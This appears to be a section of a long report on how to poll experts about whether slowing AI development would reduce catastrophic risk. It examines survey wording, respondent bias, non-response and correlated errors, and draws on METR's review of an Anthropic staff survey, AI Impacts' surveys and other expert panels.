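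Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in Anthropic's argument. The reviewers pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers completely, for example by writing code, running experiments and analysing results while people chose the overall direction.

METR eventually agreed that the risk from this model was very low, as the survey had suggested, but it needed other evidence to reach that conclusion. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in the risk report, METR would probably have disagreed.

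The review shows how the survey's questions and follow-ups could have produced a reassuring result almost regardless of what the employees thought. It doesn't show that any of them slanted their answers to protect the company or the value of their shares, and nearly a third at first gave the answer less convenient for their employer.

### The next survey

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported another survey, this time of 18 people. One thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of becoming one after three months of work on its tooling. Anthropic suspected that a clarifying conversation would have lowered these numbers, as it had for the previous model, but did not hold one.

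Most of the apparent change in the published results, from none out of 16 in February to five out of 18 in April, seems to come from how Anthropic handled the answers. Before the follow-ups in February, five of the 16 employees (31%) had declined to answer "unlikely", compared with 28% in April. The questions may not have been identical, and both groups were small.

Anthropic based its decision about the new model more on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, than on the survey. After talking to employees and watching how they worked, the officer judged that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. Anthropic admitted that it is hard to show outsiders the basis for such a judgement, which is a general difficulty with inside knowledge. The officer may well have known more than any test could show, but nobody outside the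 company can check. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic still believed AI had not doubled the pace of its progress, the point at which it expects self-improving AI to become a concern, but was less confident of this than before.

Organisers could easily make the same mistakes in a poll about a slowdown. If the smallest reduction in risk that experts could choose were "less than 5 points", those who expected almost no effect would look the same as those who expected a cut of four points. If the organisers then telephoned only the experts who thought the slowdown would raise the risk, to check that they had understood the question, the panel would probably look more favourable to the slowdown than it really was.

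### Outsiders who depend on access

The review also shows a pressure on people outside the companies. METR could examine the survey only because Anthropic chose to share it, and METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review before publication and, during this trial period, could also veto the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR published its criticisms. METR says it wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

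A veto matters even if the company never uses it. Readers see only the reviews that companies allow, and a reviewer who hopes to be invited back may soften a criticism without being asked. Nobody has shown that this happened here. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that it was working on a review, so people would have noticed if none had appeared.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Arrangements like this weaken the claim that only employees have inside evidence. An outside evaluator who has worked with four companies may have a broader view than an employee who knows one of them in detail.

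### Think-tank staff

People at governance think tanks may know from their contacts with officials which rules a government would enforce, which can decide whether a slowdown would work. The obvious suspicions are that their funding and shared social circles bias them, but there is little evidence on either. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel offers some evidence on social circles, since giving less weight to members with ties to effective altruism made no meaningful difference to its results. However, most of its questions were about AI progress rather than policy.

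*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) compares the views of experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, which here means think tanks and other nonprofits. The Centre for the Governance of AI, itself a think tank, invited 92 experts in the spring of 2023, and 51 replied. They rated up to 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do, such as test models for dangerous abilities before release, from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree").

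| Sector | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| AI companies | 1.54 |
| Civil society | 1.36 |
| Universities | 1.16 |
| All respondents | 1.39 |

Company staff were the group most keen on new obligations for AI companies, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they simply defended their employers. The survey was anonymous, so they had no need to impress anyone.

But the organisers picked people for their knowledge of safety and governance, so the company staff who took part were not typical employees and would naturally support practices that make up their own work. Many of the statements also described things that at least one company already did or planned to do, and those are easy to agree with. Some of the most demanding ideas had less support from the respondents as a whole. Avoiding sudden jumps in ability averaged only 0.6, and notifying other companies averaged 0.4.

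The differences are also less certain than they look. Schuett and colleagues report that company staff agreed significantly more than each of the other two groups, but their test treated every rating as a separate observation, although each person gave about 45. Someone who tends to tick "strongly agree" would therefore count about 45 times. The study found no significant differences between the groups on individual statements.

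The survey is now mostly of historical interest, because companies have since adopted several of the practices. It also measured approval of each practice, not its effect on the risk.

### Technical and strategy researchers in 2021

An older survey comes closer to asking about the effect of an action. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Forty-four replied.

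Bensinger first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did not do enough technical safety research. He explained that he was comparing this with an otherwise similar world that made an enormous effort, such as having ten thousand excellent researchers work on the problem for 200 years. He then asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second.

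Technical researchers appeared more worried than strategy researchers. Bensinger looked at the 19 technical and strategy researchers who named one of the main research organisations as their employer. Ten of the 15 who did technical safety work gave more than 10% on the first question, compared with one of the other four.

Answers also seemed to vary by employer. At least four people at the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed research centre at Oxford, gave about 10% on both questions. A commenter noted that MIRI staff had given much higher numbers than everyone else.

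Neither difference measures bias. People who already think the danger is great may choose to work at MIRI, MIRI may persuade the people it hires, or its staff may have better arguments. (A later section covers how people say their views change once they work inside an AI company.) The samples are also tiny, and 17 of the 44 respondents did not name an employer.

Social pressure could have pushed the answers either way. Bensinger warned that some respondents knew he considered the risk high and might have wanted to agree with him. Another commenter recalled twice giving unusually low probabilities that advanced AI would arrive soon when talking to people who were likely to find high numbers off-putting, and noticing this only afterwards. First-hand accounts of distorting an estimate for social reasons are rare, but one person's recollection doesn't show how common the habit is.

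Bensinger also misjudged his colleagues' opinions. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like the first question. In 2021 the figure was 58%. Opinions may have shifted in the meantime, but people who work in a small field can evidently be wrong about what their colleagues believe.

Even these specialists interpreted the question differently. One answered 15%, assuming that the ten thousand researchers would hand a blueprint to the people building AI, who might ignore it. This respondent would have answered about 30% if the researchers were to build the AI themselves. Another pointed out that a world with so much safety research would probably also put far more effort into governance, and wasn't sure whether to count that. Differences between groups in a survey like this could therefore come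 partly from how people in different jobs read the question.

### Research skill and strategic judgement

Organisers who choose individuals instead of groups often look for people with impressive research. Neel Nanda, a prominent researcher in mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour), has argued that this is a mistake. After his talks, people often ask him whether his field will make AI safe, or whether the work matters if some companies ignore safety, and he thinks they take his answers far too seriously.

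Nanda's main reason is feedback. Someone who studies the inside of a model can run an experiment and find out within days that an idea was wrong, while someone with a theory about how governments will respond to advanced AI may wait years to find out, or never find out. Nanda suspects that some researchers do excellent work where they are regularly corrected by results, but form poor opinions where they aren't and never revise them.

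Strategic questions also require knowledge that technical researchers aren't hired for. Nanda's examples include how much extra cost companies would accept for safety, whether governments would take over AI development, and which kinds of catastrophe are most likely. A strategist needs some technical knowledge, mainly enough to notice when an argument makes no sense. It also helps to spend time thinking about the problem and talking to others who think about it, although Nanda warns that people's opinions are often largely those of the people they talk to most.

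He does think research skill is some evidence of good judgement, and that exceptionally original research is better evidence, especially from someone who has produced it more than once. One commenter added that well-known researchers have more access to confidential information and influential people, which generally improves their views on strategy, but that more people also try to persuade them of things.

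Another commenter, who works on AI policy, thought that the link between research and strategy depends on the field. The commenter argued that interpretability researchers get so much quick feedback that they have little practice working without it, while political science is good training. Nanda asked how anyone could tell who was good at strategy when there is so little feedback. The commenter suggested influence on policy as a sign, and Nanda objected that many influential politicians have been incompetent in other ways.

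The argument in that exchange gives organisers a reason to trust famous technical researchers less on whether a slowdown would help, but no reason to trust anyone else more. Strategy researchers work on the questions where feedback is scarcest, so they may have learned less from their years of experience than they would have from as many years in a laboratory. Nanda looks for people with a record of correct predictions that were not obvious, and gives particular credit to those who turned out to be right when he had thought them wrong. This is a form of accuracy weighting, and it works only if some of their predictions can already be checked.

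His argument rests on experience and general reasoning, and nobody has tested it by scoring researchers on both skills. It still supports giving extra weight to an interpretability researcher's judgement of what another year of interpretability research would achieve, but not of how China would respond to a slowdown.

### Academic researchers

University researchers can usually publish what they find, including results that would embarrass a company. They cover a much wider range of methods and applications than any one company's staff, and few would lose money if a particular model turned out to be dangerous. But most have no access to frontier models before release. They also have their own worries about industry, which a majority of AI researchers think has too much say over research priorities.

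In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London ran the largest survey to compare academics with researchers in industry. They invited nearly 100,000 people who had recently written papers on AI and analysed 4,260 complete responses. About 77% of these respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or government. The survey included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered.

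About 3% of respondents named existential risk. More common answers were malicious use (11%), other misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Karanam, who did most of the sorting into categories, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure was consistent between academia and industry, and that a larger group worried about whether people could control advanced AI.

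We might expect a difference here if working for a company made researchers play down the danger or gave them alarming information, but the question could easily miss one. At most about 850 of the answers came from outside universities and research organisations, so a share of 3% is fewer than 30 people, and a true difference of one percentage point could go unnoticed. "Industry" also covers every kind of firm, and few of these people would have worked on frontier models.

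The question is also about each person's main worry, which is weak evidence of how likely they think each risk is. A researcher might put the chance of human extinction at 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and still worry more about fraud and propaganda they expect next year. So the two surveys don't contradict each other.

Researchers in industry did differ from academics on some other questions. More of them thought that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, and almost none named damage to the environment as their main worry, compared with 2% of academics. A tendency to defend their employers could explain both differences. But it would not explain why researchers in industry were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%).

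People's beliefs about the future mattered more than where they worked. Among researchers who thought that artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5% were most worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. A panel balanced between universities and companies could therefore still be lopsided if most of its members share the same expectations about AI.

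### Whether the closest are the least certain

O'Donovan and colleagues draw on Donald MacKenzie's idea of the "certainty trough", from the sociology of technology. People who work directly on a technology are uncertain about it because they know how often it fails and how much judgement goes into each result. People one step away, such as managers and enthusiastic users, see the finished results and are more confident. If this holds for AI, the least certain answers might come from those who know the most, so organisers should be wary of giving more weight to people because they sound sure.

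O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their results support this idea, but their survey is weak evidence for it because it didn't ask people how certain they were, and the published results don't compare researchers at different distances from the technology. The comparisons with the British public don't settle the matter either. When asked whether companies should be free to train models on public text and images, 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. If people were simply less certain the closer they were to the technology, the researchers should have given that answer more often, although most of the public are much more than one step away.

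The paper also cites an earlier survey, in which 41% of AI scientists and 21% of the public saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. Scientists seem more torn than the public, but they aren't necessarily more uncertain, because someone can be quite sure that AI will do a great deal of both good and harm.

Organisers of polls about a slowdown could test the certainty trough by asking each person for a range as well as a single number, and by asking how much time they have spent working with frontier models. If people close to the technology gave wider ranges, that would support the idea, but it wouldn't show that their central estimates were better.

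### Whether organisers can correct for bias

Correcting for a group's bias would mean adding percentage points to its average estimate or subtracting them. Suppose company staff expect a slowdown to lower the risk by 2 points. One organiser thinks that owning company shares makes staff play down the benefits, and adjusts the figure to 3 points. Another thinks that safety staff exaggerate the danger and therefore the benefits of slowing down, and adjusts it to 1 point. The surveys described here could not settle which organiser is right. Either correction would add the organiser's own opinion to the result, while appearing only to remove the staff's bias.

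Forecasters have underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. This is the clearest bias that anyone has measured against real outcomes, and it could justify raising a panel's forecasts of what AI will soon be able to do. Correcting the panel's estimate of a slowdown's effect is harder. If AI is improving faster than the panel thinks, people have less time to prepare, so an extra year could help more than the panel estimated. But rivals that did not slow down would also catch up sooner, which could make the slowdown less useful or even harmful.

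Faults in a survey's method are much easier to deal with than faults in its respondents. METR recommended that Anthropic use neutral wording, ask more people, and let employees give any percentage or at least add an option such as "less than 1%". It also asked the company to report how much access to the model each group of respondents had. Organisers who need to clarify answers can contact all respondents, or a random sample of them, and publish the results from before and after.

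They can also measure the effect of wording by giving two versions of a question to randomly chosen halves of the panel. One half might read that the organisers want to know whether a slowdown would reduce the risk, and the other half whether a slowdown would increase it. With enough people, a gap between the halves would show how much the wording matters, and averaging their answers would cancel some of the distortion.

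Nobody can assign shares to experts at random in the same way, but organisers can ask respondents whether they own any and publish separate average estimates for owners and non-owners. A small gap between the averages would be mildly reassuring, but a large one would be hard to interpret, because employees with the most shares have often been at the company longest and may also know the most about its models.

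## Who gets onto the panel and how far their opinions are independent

Neutral wording and sensible weights don't make a poll reliable if its panel is unrepresentative. Selection bias arises when the people organisers invite, or the people who enter the field, hold different views from the group the organisers want to learn about. Non-response bias arises when invitees who answer hold different views from those who don't. Panel members can also make correlated errors, meaning that they tend to make the same mistakes, often because they learned their views from one another.

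A larger sample reduces the effect of chance but does not correct any of these faults. Suppose a field has 20,000 researchers. Half expect a slowdown to lower the risk of catastrophe by 4 points and half expect it to raise the risk by 2, so the average is −1 point. If 5% of the first half and 15% of the second half answer a survey, the organisers get 2,000 replies with an average of +0.5 points, which has the wrong sign. Inviting another 20,000 people like these would double the number of replies and leave the average at +0.5.

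A longer list of invitees reduces selection bias only if it includes different kinds of people. A poll answered by every expert in the world would show exactly what the field believes, but the experts' errors could still be correlated, because they could all be wrong for the same reason.

### The Summit on Existential Security

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. The organisers surveyed attendees in February 2026, before that year's meeting, and published results for the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers.

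The respondents' median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The question did not mention AI, so these figures include other causes. Most of the published comments are about AI, but one respondent was thinking partly of nuclear war. Some respondents distinguished sharply between the two outcomes, and one put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

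Answers at the summit ranged from 5% to 95%. The lowest matched the median answer of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, though the questions differed. We would expect this from selection into the field. As one commenter on the results pointed out, people who think the danger is remote have little reason to become leaders in AI safety, and researchers who worry mainly about AI's present harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend. The organisers also warned that their sample probably leans towards people who already think these risks deserve attention.

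Respondents then rated whether people working on these risks should direct more or fewer resources to various problems, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Support was clearly strongest for work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power and perhaps set up a permanent authoritarian state. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more effort on it, and the average rating was +0.78. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, a slight lean towards less effort that came almost entirely from people who expect artificial general intelligence after 2032.

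One commenter called the process an echo chamber, saying that the organisers invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, gave them memos by some of the most respected people in that circle, polled them, and presented the result as what leaders in AI safety think. Several widely read memos had argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover. The commenter guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk.

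An organiser accepted that an event on existential risk selects for certain views, but thought the memos mattered less than the commenter suggested. The organisers highlighted some memos at first but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and memos about the dangers of AI that does obey its developers did very well. Many attendees had probably thought about these questions long before, and the organiser thought it likely, though without full data, that many had answered before reading the memos.

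The votes don't show whether those memos persuaded attendees or whether attendees already agreed with them. The organisers could learn something by comparing survey answers from before and after the memos appeared, although people who answer early may differ from those who answer late. A better test would be to send the memos to a random half of the attendees before the survey and to the other half afterwards.

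A second commenter named five groups outside the circle that the first had described, including people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The second commenter was more concerned that a meeting of this size mixes a few original thinkers with many other people, and thought that inviting each group's strongest critics of the consensus would be a better sign of diversity than a count of attendees.

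The question about resources was also ambiguous. Suppose misaligned AI now gets 60 of the field's 100 dollars, and two attendees both want it to get half. One imagines the total growing to 150 dollars, of which misaligned AI would get 75, and answers "more". The other imagines the total staying at 100 dollars, of which misaligned AI would get 50, and answers "less". The first commenter suspected that respondents had split in this way and that the result on misaligned AI was therefore unsurprising.

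That could easily have changed the sign of the result on misaligned AI. The 59 ratings add up to about −8, so the average would have been zero if four people had answered "more" instead of "less". For human takeover, 23 people would have had to switch from "more" to "less" to bring the average to zero. The misaligned AI result is therefore too fragile to guide a funder, but the human takeover result probably describes what these 59 people thought.

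Neither result estimates how an action would change the risk. One respondent wanted a slowdown, pause or moratorium to be a separate category and would have rated it "much more". The survey had no such option, so we can't tell how many others would have agreed.

### AI Impacts' surveys of published researchers

The research group AI Impacts chooses experts by where they have published rather than by reputation. For its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace has led four times since 2016, the team writes individually to every researcher it can reach who has published in certain leading conferences or journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, for which the team expanded its list from two venues to six.

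The latest round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies (10%). It analysed 1,580 of the replies, after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

The median probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment from AI rose from 5% in 2023 to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Few people choose numbers between 5% and 10%, so a small change in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. When the team combined three versions of the question, 51% of the answers were 10% or higher. If two in every hundred respondents had answered 5% instead of 10%, the combined median would have fallen below 10%.

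The survey also asked what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic. Of the respondents, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. The share who preferred a much slower pace had risen from 5% to 9%. The question was about optimism in general, not the effect on risk, but the answers suggest that AI researchers disagree about whether a slowdown would be good.

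With opinion so evenly divided, even a small non-response bias could hide a real majority on one side. If 11% of the researchers who prefer a slower pace had replied but only 9% of those who prefer a faster one, supporters of faster progress would outnumber supporters of slower progress by about 7 percentage points in the whole group. A two-point difference in response rates would be very hard to detect.

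Even with broad recruitment, the survey probably under-represents researchers at frontier AI companies, because they publish less at these venues than they used to. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI would start to improve itself at an explosive rate. If that difference holds more widely, a survey with too few company researchers will make the field look more sceptical than it is.

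Recruiting company staff directly can also produce an unrepresentative panel. The nonprofit Palisade Research filmed 22 interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* covers the first 12. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about a half and Neel Nanda at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledged that it had found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to accept, and that members of safety teams were over-represented. Their reasons may be worth hearing, but an average of their numbers would be a poor guide to what company staff in general believe.

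### Whether the missing replies matter

A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum post about the 2023 round, doubted the value of a survey with a 15% response rate. The commenter argued that many researchers aren't very worried about AI and that these people may not have opened the survey. The answers alone can't rule this out, since most invitees didn't reply.

AI Impacts has several reasons to think the bias is small. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction. The team offered respondents $50 and sent many reminders, which should attract people with no strong feelings about the subject. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos and affiliations, some connected to AI safety, and found no systematic difference in response rates, though this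 was not a careful experiment.

About 95% of those who answered at least one question in the 2023 survey reached the end. If the questions about extinction put many people off, more should have quit on reaching them. The completion rate is therefore good evidence that few people abandoned the survey in protest, but weaker evidence about those who never started, because someone who has already spent ten minutes on a paid survey has more reason to finish it than someone else has to begin.

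The best check used a question on how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only about 10% said "a great deal". Among those who said "a little" or "very little", the median risk estimate was still 5%, so the headline figure did not depend on people with a special interest in AI risk.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This seems to conflict with the AI Impacts result, but that survey asked how much people had thought about a broad subject, whereas this one asked about familiarity with particular safety concepts. Someone can spend years thinking about AI's effect on society without encountering the technical arguments about alignment. Even if familiarity and concern are correlated, that wouldn't show that learning the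 arguments makes people worry, because worried people may read more about safety.

AI Impacts also looked up details of people who had not replied. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia took part at 84% of the average rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower participation would have made the published risk estimate slightly too low.

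These checks make it unlikely that worried researchers produced the 5% median by answering in much larger numbers than everyone else. They don't rule out smaller biases, and the response rate has since fallen from 15% to 10%, which leaves more room for them.

### Wording and the critics

AI Impacts tests its questions by having people think aloud as they answer, and it gives different versions of some questions to random groups. In 2023, the median probability was 5% that AI advances would cause extinction or disempowerment, and 10% that humans' inability to control AI would do so. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. Mentioning loss of control probably helped people imagine how the catastrophe might happen.

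The way a question is asked can make a much larger difference. In the latest round, the median date for an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but for the automation of every occupation it was 2098. AI Impacts also cites an earlier experiment by other researchers, in which people first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered the usual question. Grace knows of only one study with this result and doubts that it applies widely, but no difference between groups of experts in this field is close to that large.

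Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the 2023 survey, but he objected to its whole approach and declined after reading the questions, so the results leave out his views. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many questions are written from the perspective of people who fear an AI catastrophe, and that some require respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at everything. He also doubts that most respondents analyse the risk carefully, and notes that nobody asks them to justify their answers.

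Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the choice of venues because it left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Adding those conferences would fill that gap but wouldn't bring in people like Mitchell, who ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer requests for work from strangers. She suspected that such surveys attract junior researchers with less email and people eager to have their say.

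Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers think the risk is a real concern, and that at least one survey should find out. She responded to the suggestion that funding from effective altruists had influenced the survey by saying that her colleagues' beliefs vary and that she had written a detailed case against expecting AI to wipe out humanity.

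Grace's defence works for the purpose she describes, because the survey is good evidence that worry about catastrophe is common among AI researchers, which some people used to deny. Dietterich's criticism matters more for anyone using the 10% as an estimate of the actual risk, and Grace herself calls the forecasts rough and probably not very reliable.

### How many independent opinions a panel is worth

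A respondent's error is the gap between their answer and the one that somebody with all the available evidence, and perfect judgement, would give. The correlation between two people's errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. When everyone has equal weight and errors of similar size, the effective number of opinions is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

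where n is the number of people and r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0, each person counts as a full independent opinion. If r is 1, the whole panel is worth one person. The formula comes from the typical error of an average. With independent errors, the square of that typical error shrinks in proportion to n, but correlation makes it 1 + (n − 1)r times larger, because each person shares part of their error with the n − 1 others.

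With a correlation of 0.3, the 59 summit respondents are equivalent to 59/18.4, or 3.2, independent opinions. The 0.3 is an assumption, since nobody has measured the correlation for this group. The table compares the summit with the 1,489 people who answered one of AI Impacts' three extinction questions in the latest round.

| Average correlation | 59 people | 1,489 people | Upper limit for any number of people |
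|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1,489 | None |
| 0.01 | 37 | 94 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The effective number of opinions in a group cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between its members' opinions. If r is 0.3, adding 1,430 people raises the effective number by only about 0.1. A worldwide survey of researchers probably has a lower correlation than a meeting of people who read one another's memos, so its effective number may be several times higher, but that would be due to the variety of its respondents rather than how many there are.

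The correlation between the experts' errors is hard to estimate because a shared error moves all the answers together and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. The summit answers had a standard deviation of 24 points. If the errors were independent, the mean of 34% would have a typical error of about 3 points. If the correlation were 0.3, the same set of answers would give a mean with a typical error of about 16 points.

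Organisers could estimate the correlation between experts' errors by checking how often the same people were wrong in the same direction on seed questions, as nearly everyone was about the Millennium Prize Problems. But the correlation for one kind of question may not apply to another, because people could share mistakes about the pace of AI progress and make separate ones about how governments would respond to it.

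Close agreement can be a sign that opinions are not independent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question that AI Impacts had asked researchers. The median answer in this 2026 study was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. According to the study, these are not independent judgements, because the models probably echo their training data, which includes published polls of experts. If the correlation between the models' errors is 0.9, all 241 together carry about as much information as 1.1 independent opinions.

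Panellists' errors about an action's effect may be more or less correlated than their errors about the level of risk. If everyone on a panel overstates the risk by 10 points both with and without a slowdown, the shared error disappears when the organisers subtract one answer from the other. But if everyone has read the same mistaken report about how quickly China could catch up, the error affects only the answers that assume a slowdown, and the subtraction doesn't remove it.

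Organisers can get more independent opinions by recruiting from separate circles than by recruiting more people from one. Sixty people from a single circle, with a correlation of 0.3, are worth about 3.2 independent opinions. Twenty people from each of three circles are worth about 9, if the correlation is 0.3 within each circle and zero between them. Real circles overlap, so the true gain would be smaller. Collecting everyone's answers before sending out any memos would also help, although it can't undo what people have already learned from one another.

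## What experts are disagreeing about

Two experts may disagree about whether a slowdown would lower the risk because they expect different things to happen, picture different slowdowns, or care about different outcomes. Organisers can quickly fix an ambiguous question, but experts may disagree for decades about how societies respond to danger.

Most disagreements have at least one of four sources: what the question means, facts that people will soon be able to observe, background models of how the world works, and values.

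### How to find the source

To check whether experts understood a question differently, organisers can ask what each of them pictured, rewrite the question with those details fixed, and ask it again. Any disagreement that disappears came from different readings of the question. Organisers can also misinterpret their own questions. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked its members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed the rapid scenario, and the average answer was 23%. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported this figure as a plain probability, then corrected it. The two differ because an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario thinks there is no chance that most of the panel will.

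Experts may also disagree about what will happen in the next few years, such as whether an AI system will pass a certain test by 2030. Organisers can ask each expert how likely the event is, and what their risk estimate would be if it happens and if it doesn't. If the experts' estimates would be close once everyone knew the result, their disagreement is about that event. A crux is an observable question like this one, whose answer would change the views of people who disagree.

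Background models are general beliefs that no single event is likely to settle, such as the belief that societies usually adapt to a new technology in time. To test whether they explain a disagreement, organisers can ask the experts again, telling them all to assume the same events up to 2030. If the question is clear, any remaining gap between their answers comes from different ideas about what those events would lead to.

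A survey can test for disagreement about values by giving every expert the same forecast of what would happen with and without a slowdown, then asking whether they would support one. Those who still disagree care about different things. A question about the effect on risk should leave values out, but words such as "beneficial" or "severe" can bring them back in.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025, updated 2026) estimates how common different sources of disagreement are in public debate. The study used several language models to compare the arguments of optimistic and pessimistic guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. Where two guests reached incompatible conclusions about existential risk, the models searched for root disagreements, which would remain even if the guests settled all the others. About 40% of the root disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about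 current facts and 11% about values, which leaves about 4% for definitions.

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy give estimates of the risk at opposite extremes, but both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

Podcast guests are not a representative panel, and they mostly discussed how dangerous AI is, not what a particular action would do. Values may matter more when people discuss actions. In the same study, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio agreed that AI would eliminate jobs. They disagreed partly about facts, such as whether the gains would spread widely, but also about whether a change that helps people on average calls for urgent government action.

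### Whether to take a job that advances AI

80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances AI capabilities, meaning one that makes AI systems better at some skill. Eleven replied, and *Anonymous advice* gives their answers almost unedited. The answers date from 2022 or early 2023, since one expert cites attendance at a 2021 conference and another writes as if GPT-4 has not yet been released. They are useful as examples of reasoning but a poor guide to what these people think today.

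Three of the experts (3, 5 and 9) were largely against taking such jobs, three (8, 10 and 11) were largely in favour, and five thought it depended on the job. These numbers don't show how the field as a whole is divided, because 80,000 Hours chose people it knew to have a range of views and half of them didn't answer.

Expert 4 listed six considerations. People who care about safety would gain skills and could build support for safety inside their companies, both of which are good. Faster progress would leave less time for safety work and for such people to reach senior positions, but fewer groups would be building advanced AI at the critical moment. It would also leave less time for geopolitics to change, which could be good or bad. Expert 4 thought the considerations on each side were of similar size, so nobody should be confident of the answer.

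When large benefits and harms nearly cancel, people can agree about almost everything and still disagree about whether the net effect is good or bad. Suppose two experts both put the harms of taking a job at 10 units. If the first puts the benefits at 11 and the second at 9, the first will recommend the job and the second will advise against it.

The table shows the main points on which the answers differ, with the experts' numbers in brackets.

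| Consideration | For taking the job | Against taking it | Where the answers part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for safety work | One person hardly speeds up AI (8, 10) | Safety work is already behind and needs every month (3, 9) | How much one person speeds up AI, and what a lost month costs |
| Number of competitors | Large companies on good terms could stop reckless newcomers (11) | Exciting results attract newcomers (5) | Whether the work makes the field more or less crowded |
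| Influence inside companies | Staff can change a company's norms and decisions (8, 10) | The harm from faster progress is far greater, and refusing to join has influence too (3) | How much one employee can change |
| Change of views on the job | Precautions can limit it (1, 4) | Staff may stop worrying for bad reasons (1, 4) | Little disagreement about the danger |

Expert 3 gave the clearest argument about time. Suppose a safety problem takes 20 years to solve without advanced AI to study and 10 years with it, and humanity would survive for only five years after building advanced AI. If progress before and after that point adds up, those five years are enough for half the work, so people need ten years beforehand for the other half. They would finish in time if advanced AI were 11 years away, but not if someone sped it up by two years and left them only nine.

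Expert 6 pointed out that faster AI development could give people more useful time. If companies spend more on training now, they have less room to increase spending suddenly later, so progress may be slower when AI is close to matching people. Suppose that, in Expert 3's example, the two-year speed-up also gave people a sixth year of work with advanced AI. They would do 45% of the work before advanced AI arrives and 60% after, which is just enough. Whether the speed-up does harm therefore depends on whether it lengthens the period with advanced AI, which neither expert could observe in advance.

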